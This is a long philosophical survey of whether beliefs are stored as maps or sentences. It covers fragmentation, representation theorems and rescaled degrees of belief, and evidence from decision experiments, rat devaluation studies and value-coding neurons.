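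The map view has a clear advantage in explaining beliefs that people hold without having considered them, such as Dennett's example that zebras don't wear overcoats. Most people believe that there are fewer than 100 planets in the solar system, fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on. One small map of the solar system accounts for all of these beliefs.

### When a belief has no vehicle of its own

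Suppose Sam is standing on the peak and sets off southeast because he believes the oasis is there. No separate mark on his map has that content, so it is unclear what "because" refers to.

Lewis answers that if beliefs are map-like, then "beliefs" is a "bogus plural". We have beliefs in the way that we have the mumps or the shivers, and nobody asks how many mumps a patient has. He thinks grammar cannot settle whether the plural is genuine. If it turned out that a single firing of some neuron sets a person shivering for four seconds, and that the neuron fires every two seconds during a long bout, we could sensibly count overlapping shivers. Similarly, if the brain stores separate sentences, we can count beliefs.

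Lewis holds that content belongs primarily to the whole system of a person's beliefs and desires. He accepts that this system may divide into smaller parts with contents of their own, but his theory does not require it. Unlike Dennett, who was satisfied with a pattern in the behaviour, Lewis takes the system to be a real inner state that changes in response to perception and causes behaviour. Sam and his neighbour can have very different maps and still share the belief that the oasis is southeast of the peak, because it lies there on both maps.

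Lewis has no objection to calling it "one belief" to have some map or other on which the oasis is southeast of the peak, provided we do not treat this belief as a cause. The belief covers a huge variety of possible maps, and only Sam's actual map moved him. Lewis makes a related point about meat fried in Footscray. It would be absurd to say that the meat cooked because it had the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora.

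On the map theory, saying that Sam went southeast because he believed the oasis was there means that his whole system of belief caused him to go, and that the oasis was there according to that system. This is too weak, because Sam's map also put the coast 5 km north of the peak, and that is not why he went southeast. A map theorist can add that the belief must have made a difference to what he did. Sam would have gone another way if his map had put the oasis elsewhere, but not if it had put the coast elsewhere.

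This gives the right answer for Sam but not for Alice, who had two reasons to go to her office. If either was enough, she would still have gone if the other were altered in her map. Jackson and Pettit's program explanation had the same difficulty. The map theorist could say that a person acts on whatever they read from the map at the time, and that Alice read only that her assistant was in. But what she read would then be a separate state with its own content. Fodor could accept this, since he required an explicit representation only while a belief is having an effect.

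### Beliefs that are hard to draw

Margolis and Laurence raise two objections to the map theory, although they say they do not want to press them. The first is that some thoughts must have a single content, whereas no part of a map does. The sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" has just that content and leaves out the size of the cities and everything around them, and understanding a sentence generally involves having a thought with the same content. A map theorist can reply that this argument concerns the thoughts people have while they listen or speak. Sam may have a thought with a single content when he answers a question about the oasis, even if what he stored beforehand was a map.

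Their other objection is that many beliefs seem impossible to put on a map. They give three examples:

- that it isn't true that either determinism is false or people don't have free will;
- that Sam believes that Cathy said that Dave hoped that she would win;
- that if you were to put some sugar in this coffee, it would dissolve.

Even simple negative and either-or beliefs are hard to show on an ordinary map. A cartographer can leave the area west of the peak blank to show that there is no oasis there, but then a blank cannot also mean that nobody has looked. If Sam thinks that the oasis is either east or west of the peak, he has no single place to mark it.

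Stalnaker's account of content as a division of possibilities suggests a reply. We can describe Sam's opinions by a collection of maps, one for each way he thinks things might be. In this case the oasis is east of the peak on some maps and west of it on the others. If he is sure there is no oasis, none of the maps shows one.

A collection of maps is a good way to describe what Sam believes, but a poor account of what is in his head. If he is undecided about ten independent yes-or-no questions, the collection must contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maps, and for twenty questions it must contain more than a million. He could hardly store them all. If he uses a shorter code instead, the map theorist has to show that the code is map-like.

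Other replies deal with one kind of belief at a time. Armstrong treated general beliefs as dispositions to extend the map, and the belief about the coffee could be a disposition to add dissolved sugar to the map whenever sugar goes into the coffee. A map could also have an inset labelled "according to Cathy". But the label would function as a phrase, and an inset for what Cathy said about Dave's hopes would need a second label inside the first. None of these replies accounts for the belief about determinism. The map theorist may have to concede that people store some beliefs in maps and others in sentences. This mixed view is more plausible than either pure theory, but it gives up the claim that belief as a whole is map-like.

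A related problem is that beliefs can be vague about detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone can believe there are some lakes east of the mountain without having a view on their number or shape. A cartographer who draws lakes has to draw a definite number. Real maps partly avoid this by using conventional symbols. A patch of blue hatching, for example, could mean "lakes in this area" and leave the number open, but only because the hatching does not resemble any particular lakes.

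Treating beliefs as maps also credits people with too many beliefs. Sam's new map fixes the area of the triangle between the peak, the oasis and the point on the river due south of the peak at 37.5 square kilometres (½ × 15 × 5). Few people would say that Sam believed this before he calculated it. Stalnaker gives a similar example in *Inquiry*. In 1700 King William III believed that England could avoid a war with France. Avoiding a war entails avoiding a nuclear war, but it would be odd to say that he had a belief about nuclear war.

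An obvious reply is that Sam believes only what he can easily read from the map. Schwitzgebel doubts that this line can be drawn clearly, and Kaye's account of belief had the same difficulty. According to the encyclopedia, maps may supply too many beliefs and make them too specific, while sentences supply too few and don't make them specific enough.

### More than one map

People sometimes have inconsistent beliefs, which is the hardest fact for a single map to accommodate. An ordinary map with one mark for each place cannot show an oasis both east and west of a peak, although a list can contain both claims.

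In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis wrote that he used to think that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. Since east–west and north–south are 90 degrees apart, the first two beliefs imply that the street and the railway were at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees apart, too far apart to be roughly parallel.

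Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations. In one fragment, the street ran east–west and the railway ran parallel to it; in another, the railway ran north–south and the street ran parallel to that. Each fragment was consistent, and Lewis never believed the contradiction between them. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

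Later writers call this hypothesis fragmentation. Stalnaker used it in *Inquiry* to explain why people fail to draw conclusions from what they believe. If a person has *p* in one fragment and "if *p* then *q*" in another, *q* need not follow from either fragment alone, and the person has to combine them to reach it. Fragmentation would also explain why, as Braddon-Mitchell and Fitzpatrick observed, someone who believes four things separately may have to stop and think when a quiz asks whether all four are true. If all four beliefs were on a single map, there would be nothing to work out. But fragmentation does not explain ignorance of mathematics, because on Stalnaker's account every fragment includes all necessary truths.

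Andy Egan argued in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that fragmentation can be an advantage. If people automatically believe what their senses tell them and correct it only later, some of their new beliefs will be false. In a fully unified system, each mistake could immediately affect everything else the person believes, whereas separate fragments limit how far it spreads. The map's main attraction is therefore also a risk, because a wrong report about the peak changes the rest of Sam's map as quickly as a correct one does.

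Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo extended this idea in "Fragmentation and Information Access" (2021), arguing that to explain what people do, we must specify what information they have available for each purpose. Many English speakers cannot think of a word that ends in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" is one. They have the information available for checking the word but not for finding it. Similarly, a colleague might know that Gary is chair when deciding who should sign a form, but not when choosing which office to walk to.

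The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing work by Seth Yalcin from 2021, mentions two drawbacks of having several maps, redundancy and the need for mechanisms that relate the maps to each other. For instance, Lewis's two fragments both contained the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, so if he had learned that this was false, he would have had to correct it twice. Schwitzgebel likewise thinks that several maps raise many further questions about duplication and how the maps are connected.

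Duplication weakens the case for maps over sentences. If Sam has one map for hiking and another for driving, moving the peak on the first leaves it in the wrong place on the second, just as editing one sentence leaves the others unchanged. The more fragments he has, the more his mind behaves like a list of sentences. Fragmentation may also explain too much, because we can always account for inconsistent behaviour by adding another fragment. To test the hypothesis, we would need to know in advance which fragment guides action in which situation, but Lewis worked out his example afterwards.

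## What expected-utility theory can show about inner states (from 1974)

To find out whether Sam steers by one map or several, we would have to work out how his beliefs are organised, mostly from what he does. Later writers turned Ramsey's method of measuring belief by choice into rigorous theorems. When an agent's choices meet the conditions of such a theorem, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. But some features of this description may come only from how we write it down and not from the agent, like the zero and the unit on Ramsey's scale of value.

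### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an investigator who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts settle these things, and by what principles, rather than how anyone could discover them in practice.

He proposed six principles, four of which mainly concern Karl's language. The other two connect his beliefs and desires with the physical facts:

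- According to the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the ways he could have behaved at a given moment, the one he chose should have the highest expected utility, or be tied for it.
- According to the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed if we had had his evidence and training, and his basic values should be roughly like ours.

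Lewis used "behaviour" to mean raw movement. The investigator can take it as a physical fact that Karl's fingers follow certain paths, but has to work out that he is signing a cheque.

The principle of charity, like Stalnaker's condition on how beliefs arise, rules out interpretations that pair strange beliefs with strange desires. Suppose Karl hears a forecast of rain and carries an umbrella on a cloudless day. Charity favours the interpretation that he expects rain over the interpretation that he thinks rain is impossible and loves the weight of umbrellas.

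Lewis insisted that the principles come from common sense, not from new scientific findings. He thought decision theory met this requirement because it merely systematises platitudes about belief, desire and choice. He accepted that no interpretation may fit Karl perfectly, in which case several compromises could be equally good. But he refused to believe that two different accounts of Karl's beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. A proof that they could, he wrote, would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this a credo and gave no argument for it.

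### What a representation theorem proves

The best-known representation theorem is in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the American statistician Leonard Savage. His agent ranks acts, and an act assigns a consequence to every state the world might be in. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, assigns a soaking to rain and free hands to dry weather. Savage's main conditions on the agent's preferences are roughly these:

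- The agent can compare any two acts, and anyone who prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* also prefers *f* to *h*.
- A preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their consequences differ. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- The agent ranks consequences in the same order whatever state they occur in.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
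- The agent can divide the possible states into cases as improbable as we like, which requires infinitely many states.

If an agent's preferences meet all the conditions, they fit exactly one probability function P and a utility function U that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when *f* has the higher expected utility according to P and U.

The theorem shows that P is unique only among descriptions that multiply utilities by probabilities and give each consequence the same utility in every state. It does not rule out other kinds of description or show how the agent arrives at the preferences. As *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* points out, it also does not guarantee that P measures the agent's confidence.

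The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used a different framework in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what the agent will do. In his theory P itself is usually not unique. Suppose an agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each and values them at −0.4 and 0.4, so that the average is 0. We can multiply each probability by 1 plus the value, and divide each value by that same number. Rain then gets a probability of 0.3 and a value of about −0.67, while dry weather gets 0.7 and about 0.29. The average is still 0, and if we convert every other proposition in the same way, the agent's preferences do not change, as long as nothing has a value of −1 or less. The same preferences therefore fit both an agent who thinks rain is as likely as dry weather and one who thinks it is less than half as likely. P is unique in Jeffrey's theory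 only if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be.

### Zynda's rescaled beliefs

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences like those of Savage's agent also fit a description in which the agent's degrees of belief are not probabilities. Zynda replaces every probability P with 9P + 1, so impossibility is 1 and certainty is 10. The first commuter, who thinks that rain is 30 per cent likely, then believes in rain to degree 3.7 and in dry weather to degree 7.3. These degrees break the laws of probability because they add up to 11, when they should add up to 10, the degree for certainty.

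If the commuters put these numbers into the usual formula, some of them would choose differently. For a commuter who thinks rain 20 per cent likely, the expected utility is 7.8 for taking the umbrella and 8.0 for leaving it. With the new degrees, 2.8 and 8.2, the usual formula gives 85.2 for taking it and 82 for leaving it, so the commuter would take it.

Zynda therefore changes the formula as well. For each outcome, the agent multiplies the value V by the new degree of belief and then subtracts V once:

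(9P + 1)V − V = 9PV.

Every option now scores nine times its expected utility, so the options stay in the same order. For the first commuter, taking the umbrella scores 69.3 and leaving it scores 63, so the commuter still takes it.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds four more constructions. The table applies all of them to the first commuter.

| Description | Belief in rain | Belief in dry weather | How beliefs combine with values | Take it | Leave it |
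|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.3 | 0.7 | Multiply, then add | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Ten times P | 3 | 7 | Multiply, then add | 77 | 70 |
| Zynda's 9P + 1 | 3.7 | 7.3 | Multiply, subtract the value, then add | 69.3 | 63 |
| 10 to the power P | about 2 | about 5 | Raise each belief to the power of the value, then multiply | 10^7.7 | 10^7.0 |
| P squared, with an attitude to risk | 0.09 | 0.49 | Start from the worse outcome; add the gain from the better one times the square root of the belief in it | 7.7 | 7.0 |
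| Utilities that depend on the weather | 0.6 | 0.4 | Halve all values in rain and multiply those in dry weather by 1.75; then multiply and add | 7.7 | 7.0 |

### What the descriptions have in common

Zynda's description keeps the order of the beliefs and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The commuter's confidence in dry weather is 0.4 above the confidence in rain and 0.3 below certainty. In the new numbers these gaps are 3.6 and 2.7, which have the same ratio. The description also keeps the fact that dry weather is 2⅓ times as likely as rain, although 7.3 is only about twice 3.7. Impossibility is now at 1, so we have to measure from there, which gives 6.3 and 2.7, and their ratio is 2⅓.

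This makes Zynda's numbers look like a change of scale, and it suggests that nothing in the commuter's head corresponds to the difference between 0.3 and 3.7. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also treats the range from 0 to 1 as a convention for representing strength of belief. Alan Hájek objected, in a reply to Zynda that he himself called flat-footed, that a measure which doesn't add up properly is not a probability function. That is true of the numbers, but *Realism and Representations* argues that a commuter's confidence is not a number and is probably a pattern of connections in the brain. So the claim that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability can only mean that some probability function represents them accurately, and other functions may do so too.

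The paper distinguishes several views of how much is convention. A numerical realist thinks that at most one set of numbers is correct, and so that each of the six rows in the table describes a different mind. A scalar realist thinks that the choice of unit is a convention, and so counts the first two rows as one description. A structural realist counts the first four as one, and this is the position the paper defends. A constructivist thinks that degrees of belief are only a way to summarise preferences, and so counts all six as one.

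The structural realist seems to draw the line in the right place. In the first four rows, the commuter's tastes stay the same, and we change only the notation for confidence and the formula to fit it. The fifth row adds an attitude to risk. The last row changes the commuter's tastes and makes rain more likely than dry weather, so even the order of the beliefs changes.

If the commuter has heard a reliable forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain, Lewis's principle of charity counts against a description on which they think rain more likely than not. It does not count against Zynda's description, because a 30 per cent forecast produces 3.7 on that scale. If 30 per cent and 3.7 are notations for the same state, the example does not threaten Lewis's credo. A numerical realist who thinks they describe different minds needs evidence that would distinguish them, and it is hard to imagine what that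 evidence could be.

Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is 'Real' in Probabilism?*, defends a more limited realism, on which comparative beliefs are psychologically real but numerical degrees of belief are not. On this view, the commuter really is more confident of dry weather than of rain, and 0.7 and 0.3 are a convenient way of recording many such comparisons. A person could still be twice as confident of A as of B, for example by judging that A divides into two exclusive cases, each exactly as likely as B.

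Comparing confidence between people is harder. Two forecasters who consider only a few events may rank them in the same order of likelihood, though one is nearly certain of rain and the other only fairly confident. Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, argues that comparative beliefs cannot explain such differences and that explaining them requires a fundamentally different account of confidence.

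### Beliefs without the matching preferences

The constructivist's view also faces objections unrelated to scales. In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who looks at the clouds and thinks that rain is likely. No outcome matters to him more than any other, so he has no preferences from which anyone could calculate his beliefs. They concluded that we should take degrees of belief as basic rather than define them by preferences.

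Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, start by noting that representing a cash machine as a bank teller who never tires doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, all the degrees of belief and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet still prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem would assign him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow, which he no longer has.

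A defender of the theorem can object that the case is impossible because beliefs and desires cannot diverge so completely from preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra psychological assumption that the theorem does not supply. They also find it implausible, because belief is connected to much besides preference. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk, because fear keeps them from acting on that belief.

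Lewis has a better answer to both cases, because he did not define a person's beliefs by that person's own preferences. In a 1983 postscript, he admitted having stated the problem of Karl too individualistically, as if Karl were one of a kind. A state can count as a belief because of what it typically does in creatures like Karl. Lewis later said that this leaves room for a totally paralysed person with a rich mental life, and even for a madman whose mental states have quite the wrong causes and effects. The monk's state is the one that makes other people carry umbrellas, and Holmes's new states are the ones that make Moriarty dangerous. But on this account, we can't work out a person's beliefs from their choices alone, because we also need to know which inner state they are in and what that state usually does.

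Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that theories of rational belief and choice that use degrees of belief are so insightful and powerful that they must describe some real state of mind. This is a reasonable argument against treating degrees of belief as fictions, but it cannot settle which of the six descriptions in the table is right, because all six predict the same choices.

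### Mentalism and behaviourism about utility

Economists and philosophers have disagreed in a similar way about the values in the formula. In "Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics" (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List define behaviourism as the view that preferences, beliefs and other mental states in economic theories are only constructs that redescribe what people do. A behaviourist who says that the commuter gets more utility from staying dry than from empty hands means only that the commuter's choices fit such a description. Mentalism is the view that these states are real, like electrons and other things physicists cannot observe directly. Dietrich and List argue that mentalism fits scientific practice better. They also reject the proposal that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states.

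Samir Okasha, in "On the Interpretation of Decision Theory" (2016), argues that the answer depends on what we want from the theory, and that mentalism is preferable if the aim is to describe and explain what people do. "She took the umbrella because that had the higher expected utility" doesn't explain her choice if it means only that her choices, including this one, fit a certain formula.

But Okasha thinks we need the behaviouristic interpretation to say how people ought to choose. If utility is a real quantity in the mind, such as strength of desire, somebody could reasonably ask why they ought to maximise its average rather than give more weight to the worst possible outcome. Savage's theorem does not justify maximising that average, since its utilities are whatever numbers make the formula fit.

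Meacham and Weisberg object that if a person's degrees of belief and utilities are defined as whatever makes the formula fit their preferences, then anyone who has them maximises expected utility automatically, and there is no point in advising them to. A behaviourist can answer that the advice is to have preferences that meet Savage's conditions, which many people's preferences do not meet. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is different advice. The commuter cannot use it to decide whether to take the umbrella, since either choice maximises expected utility for some beliefs and values.

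### When people break the rules

People do violate Savage's conditions, and in predictable ways. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example in the 1950s. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a version of it to 72 people in "Prospect Theory" (1979), using hypothetical sums of Israeli money:

- In one choice, 82 per cent preferred a certain 2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
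- In another, 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400.

If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the majority's first choice implies, for someone who maximises expected utility, that U(2,400) > 0.33U(2,500) + 0.66U(2,400), which simplifies to 0.34U(2,400) > 0.33U(2,500). The majority's second choice implies the reverse, that 0.34U(2,400) < 0.33U(2,500). No assignment of values to the two sums can make both inequalities true.

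Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found another violation in the early 1970s. People often chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

Meacham and Weisberg add that many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though the saving is the same. The claim that people maximise utility becomes empty if we explain this by a special pleasure in large percentage discounts, and go on to count every bias and impulse as part of what a person wants. Utility is then whatever is left of a preference after we subtract belief.

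A natural defence is that expected utility is an idealisation, like a frictionless plane. Meacham and Weisberg object that an idealisation earns its place only if no theory of similar generality does better, and they think that several do. One is Kahneman and Tversky's own prospect theory, in which people compare gains and losses with a reference point and give small probabilities more weight than they should have. (Meacham and Weisberg acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility as a description.)

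These results refute the claim that people always combine beliefs and values by the standard formula. They do not show that people lack beliefs and values, since the rival theories ascribe both to explain the same choices. Meacham and Weisberg do not deny that people have degrees of belief either. They treat degrees of belief as theoretical notions that grew out of everyday talk of confidence, and leave psychologists to find out how well these notions work.

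The rival theories make it harder to infer beliefs from choices. A man who pays too much for a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning may overestimate his chance, or he may know it exactly and give it too much weight. We may not be able to tell which from his bets alone, but we could ask him how often such tickets win, or see whether telling him the odds changes what he pays.

### Two ways to press a lever

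Experimenters can also change something inside the agent and see which behaviour changes with it. A rat that presses a lever for food pellets might have stored a value for the action itself, called a cached value, which grew each time a press brought food. Or it might represent that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are good, and work out from these that pressing is worthwhile. As long as pellets stay good, the rat behaves the same way in both cases, and the same expected-utility description fits both.

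Now suppose the pellets become disgusting. A rat that plans from its model of the situation will stop pressing at once, because pressing leads to something it no longer wants. A rat with a cached value of, say, 8 for pressing will keep pressing, because nothing has lowered that value. The value will fall only after the rat presses again and gets a disgusting pellet.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported this experiment in "Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation" (1981). Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. Adams and Dickinson then let each rat eat one of the foods and made it ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Later they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it brought no food, so the rats could not learn anything new from the results. Rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than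 rats that had come to dislike the free food. The rats must therefore have represented which food the lever brought. Dretske's model of the trained rat, in which reward simply connects an inner state to a movement, does not predict this difference.

More practice can remove the effect. Adams (1982) compared rats that had earned food for 100 presses with rats that had earned it for 500. After the food had made them ill, the first group pressed less than rats whose food had not been devalued, while the second pressed about as much. One could describe the second group as maximising expected utility if they had come to enjoy pressing for its own sake. But that kind of supposition would fit any behaviour, and it does not predict that 400 more presses would matter.

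The two processes also depend on different parts of the brain. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) damaged one of two neighbouring areas in the front of rats' brains. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area kept pressing for devalued food even after little training, while rats with damage to the infralimbic area stopped even after long training. This is good evidence for two mechanisms behind one pattern of choice. How much practice it takes to form a habit is less certain, at least in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried in five experiments to make people insensitive to devaluation by training them for longer, and failed each time.

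The devaluation test shows that a rat uses a representation of what pressing the lever produces, but not what form that representation takes. A single inner sentence or a link between two neurons could carry this much information as well as a map could.

### Neurons that encode value

Researchers have also looked for utilities directly in the brain. In "Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value" (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded 931 neurons in this region, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The choices showed how much of one juice a monkey would trade for the other. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three of apple, a neuron that encodes the value of what it chooses should respond equally to either, and they found such neurons. The responses of other neurons varied with the value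 of one of the juices on offer, or with which juice the monkey chose. The responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that utility is only a summary of choices. A mentalist would still want to know whether the monkey's choices depend on these neurons, since their activity might reflect a decision made elsewhere. Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues (2020) tested this by passing electric current into the same region. A weak current raised the apparent value of individual offers and shifted choices in the predicted direction. A strong current made choices more erratic.

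The recordings also suggest which features of a utility scale are conventional. Padoa-Schioppa (2009) found that these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same drop of juice changes their firing less when larger amounts are available. No firing rate therefore stands for a fixed amount of utility, and reading a value from a neuron requires knowing the range of values the monkey was offered.

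## Whether maps and sentences are different formats (from 2007)

Maps, like the firing rates of neurons, need rules of interpretation, and the map theorists of the 1990s did not state theirs exactly. Without exact rules, it is hard to tell whether maps are a real alternative to an inner language or only look different from one. From 2007, philosophers of mind used formal theories of maps to address this question.

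### A three-landmark map

Suppose Sam draws his desert on a sheet 4 cm square, with north at the top. The bottom left corner stands for a ford in the river. He places three markers, and we can give each position in centimetres from the left edge and from the bottom edge:

- a triangle, for a peak, at (2, 3);
- a disc, for an oasis, at (3, 2);
- a square, for a hut, at (1, 1).

One rule pairs each kind of marker with a kind of landmark. This rule is arbitrary, like a vocabulary. A second rule pairs the point (*x*, *y*) on the sheet with the place 5*x* km east and 5*y* km north of the ford. The triangle therefore stands for a peak 10 km east and 15 km north of the ford. The map is true if it meets two conditions:

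- Presence: wherever the sheet has a marker, the corresponding place has a landmark of that kind.
- Absence: wherever the sheet lacks one of the three kinds of marker, the corresponding place has no landmark of that kind.

This is a simplified version of the theory in Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi's *Parts and Places* (1999). Their version uses coloured regions instead of markers at points, so blue might stand for water. The table shows what each condition contributes.

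| What the desert is like | Presence alone | Presence and absence |
|---|---|---|
| The three landmarks are where the map puts them, and there is nothing else | True | True |
| There is also an oasis 5 km east and 15 km north of the ford | True | False |
| There is also an oasis 25 km east of the ford, beyond the edge of the sheet | True | True |
| There is also a radio mast, for which Sam has no marker | True | True |
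| The oasis is really 5 km farther west | False | False |

The rule about places needs qualifying because, as Greenberg points out in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, distances on a map are not generally proportional to distances in the world. Sam's triangle and disc are about 1.41 cm apart, which represents 7.1 km. If the peak is 2 km higher than the oasis, the straight line between them is about 7.3 km long. The map is still accurate, because it represents the landscape as projected onto a level plane from above and does not specify heights.

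### What a missing marker means

Sentences seem to have nothing like the absence condition. "The hut is empty" doesn't imply that other huts are occupied. In *Predication and Cartographic Representation*, Rescorla (2009) took this as evidence that placing a marker on a map is a different operation from applying a predicate to a name.

Blumson would drop the absence condition and explain the intuition behind it by what people expect of a helpful mapmaker. Similarly, if two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says "Portugal is too mountainous", the other will infer that Spain is not, although the speaker hasn't said so.

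Rescorla had anticipated this reply. Suppose Sam cuts off the top left corner of his sheet, where there are no markers. If a map's truth depends only on whether the things it marks are present where it marks them, the cut map is true in exactly the same circumstances as the whole one. Yet only the whole map suggests that there is no oasis in the northwest. Blumson answers that two representations can be true in the same circumstances and still create different expectations. "Portugal is too mountainous and Australia is Australia" is true whenever "Portugal is too mountainous" is, but the longer remark may suggest that Australia is not too mountainous.

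People also read blank space differently on different maps. Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022) discusses work by the philosopher Ben Bronner and gives the example of a map that marks only some national capitals, from which nobody concludes that the other countries have none. Greenberg contrasts a topographical map for hikers, where a missing lake almost certainly means no lake, with directions to a petrol station on a napkin. His theory can handle both with a small change to one rule. A feature is present *if* its marker is on the napkin, but *if and only if* its marker is on the hiking map. The intuition that blank space means absence varies greatly in strength from map to map, and conversation produces similar inferences, so it is weak evidence that maps and sentences have different formats.

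### Camp's case for a difference

The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that a system can have discrete parts and rules for combining them without being a language. She thought that a creature with simple enough needs might do all its thinking in maps. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (2018) she set out four features of the way sentences and similar structures are built:

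- The operation is digital, since it joins a small number of discrete parts, usually two at a time.
- It is universal, or nearly so. Almost any predicate can apply to almost any subject, even in "Julius Caesar was a prime number".
- It is asymmetrical, so that "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" differ in meaning.
- It is recursive, because the result can become part of a larger sentence, and so on without limit.

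Maps combine their parts in a more restricted way than sentences do. Placing a marker always means that a certain thing is at a certain place, and Sam cannot use his disc to describe anything else. This restriction follows directly if maps use spatial relations to represent spatial relations. Camp thinks this explanation makes more sense than insisting that maps have the full power of predication but mapmakers never use it. A family tree is limited in a similar way, because its branches can only represent ancestry and descent.

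Camp also doubts that points on a map work like names. If they did, a map with no assigned location would resemble a list of predicates without subjects. But if Sam erased the note about the ford and nobody knew which desert he had drawn, his map would still exclude every desert where the oasis isn't southeast of the peak. Camp's own example is a plan of the estate she would build if she won the lottery, with no site chosen.

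Mapmakers can extend maps to some of the beliefs that earlier critics found hard to draw. Stripes could mark two places as alternatives. Blumson mentions a more general method from C. S. Peirce's diagrams. Putting two statements side by side asserts both, and drawing a loop around a statement denies it. Sam could draw a loop around a disc to show that there is no oasis there. To show that the oasis is either east or west of the peak, he could draw a disc in each place, a loop around each disc, and a larger loop around both. The larger loop denies that both places lack an oasis. Such a system can also express "or" and "if" as ordinary logic uses them, since both can be defined with "and" and "not".

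But the loops Sam has added are a logical notation, and they work differently from the rest of the map. Moving a disc changes where the oasis is supposed to be, while he can stretch a loop without changing what the map represents, as long as it still encloses the same marks.

Quantifiers are harder to map. Camp observes that a map cannot show merely that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, because the mapmaker has to put that person somewhere. For "everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun", the mapmaker could put a gun symbol with every red-shirt symbol and hope that readers infer there are no other red shirts. But the map would still give each person a location, which the sentence does not.

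Maps can nonetheless have layered contents. On one map Camp imagines, the colour of a region shows its most common disease, the strength of the colour shows how frequent the disease is, and the texture shows how reliable the figures are. The texture qualifies the claim about frequency, which Camp attributes to what reliability is, not to any nesting of the marks. She concludes that the structure of maps is largely flat, but she allows exceptions, such as a city map on a computer whose buildings open into floor plans.

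Her main positive argument concerns updating. The computer scientist Ian Pratt had proposed in 1993 treating each symbol on a map as paired with a location. Sam's map would then amount to a list: triangle (2, 3), disc (3, 2), square (1, 1). Camp objects that anyone using the list has to infer how the landmarks are related, whereas the map shows it. When Sam moves the triangle, its relations to the disc and the square both change, and he could not draw a map on which only one of them did. She thinks a list of separate propositions would let him change only one.

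This is true of Sam's earlier list, which contained "the oasis is 5 km due east of the peak", but not of a list of coordinates. If Sam changes the peak's coordinates from (2, 3) to (2, 4), the peak's listed position is farther from both the oasis and the hut, and no other entry needs correcting. So automatic updating distinguishes maps from sentences about relations, but not from sentences in general.

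On paper, the map and the list still differ, because Sam can measure the gap between the triangle and the disc with a ruler but has to calculate it from the list. For inner maps this difference may disappear. Camp accepts that a map in a computer or a brain need not be literally spatial, as long as the relations between its elements change in the right way when something operates on them. A stored list of coordinates, with a routine that finds distances, might qualify as a map.

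### Contour lines and smallest parts

Blumson argues that maps and sentences explain systematic and productive thought in the same way. In both, a finite number of rules gives the meanings of an unlimited number of representations. His example from language is "the father of the father of Annette". A speaker needs to know whom "Annette" refers to, and that adding "the father of" before an expression for a person produces an expression for that person's father. The second rule can be applied to its own result, so the speaker can understand such phrases of any length.

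Contour lines work similarly. Suppose Sam replaces his triangle with a set of rings. One rule gives the smallest ring a height of 900 metres, and another makes each ring 100 metres lower than the ring just inside it. The *n*th ring from the centre is then at 900 − 100(*n* − 1) metres, so the fourth is at 600. Anyone who knows the two rules can read a hill with any number of rings.

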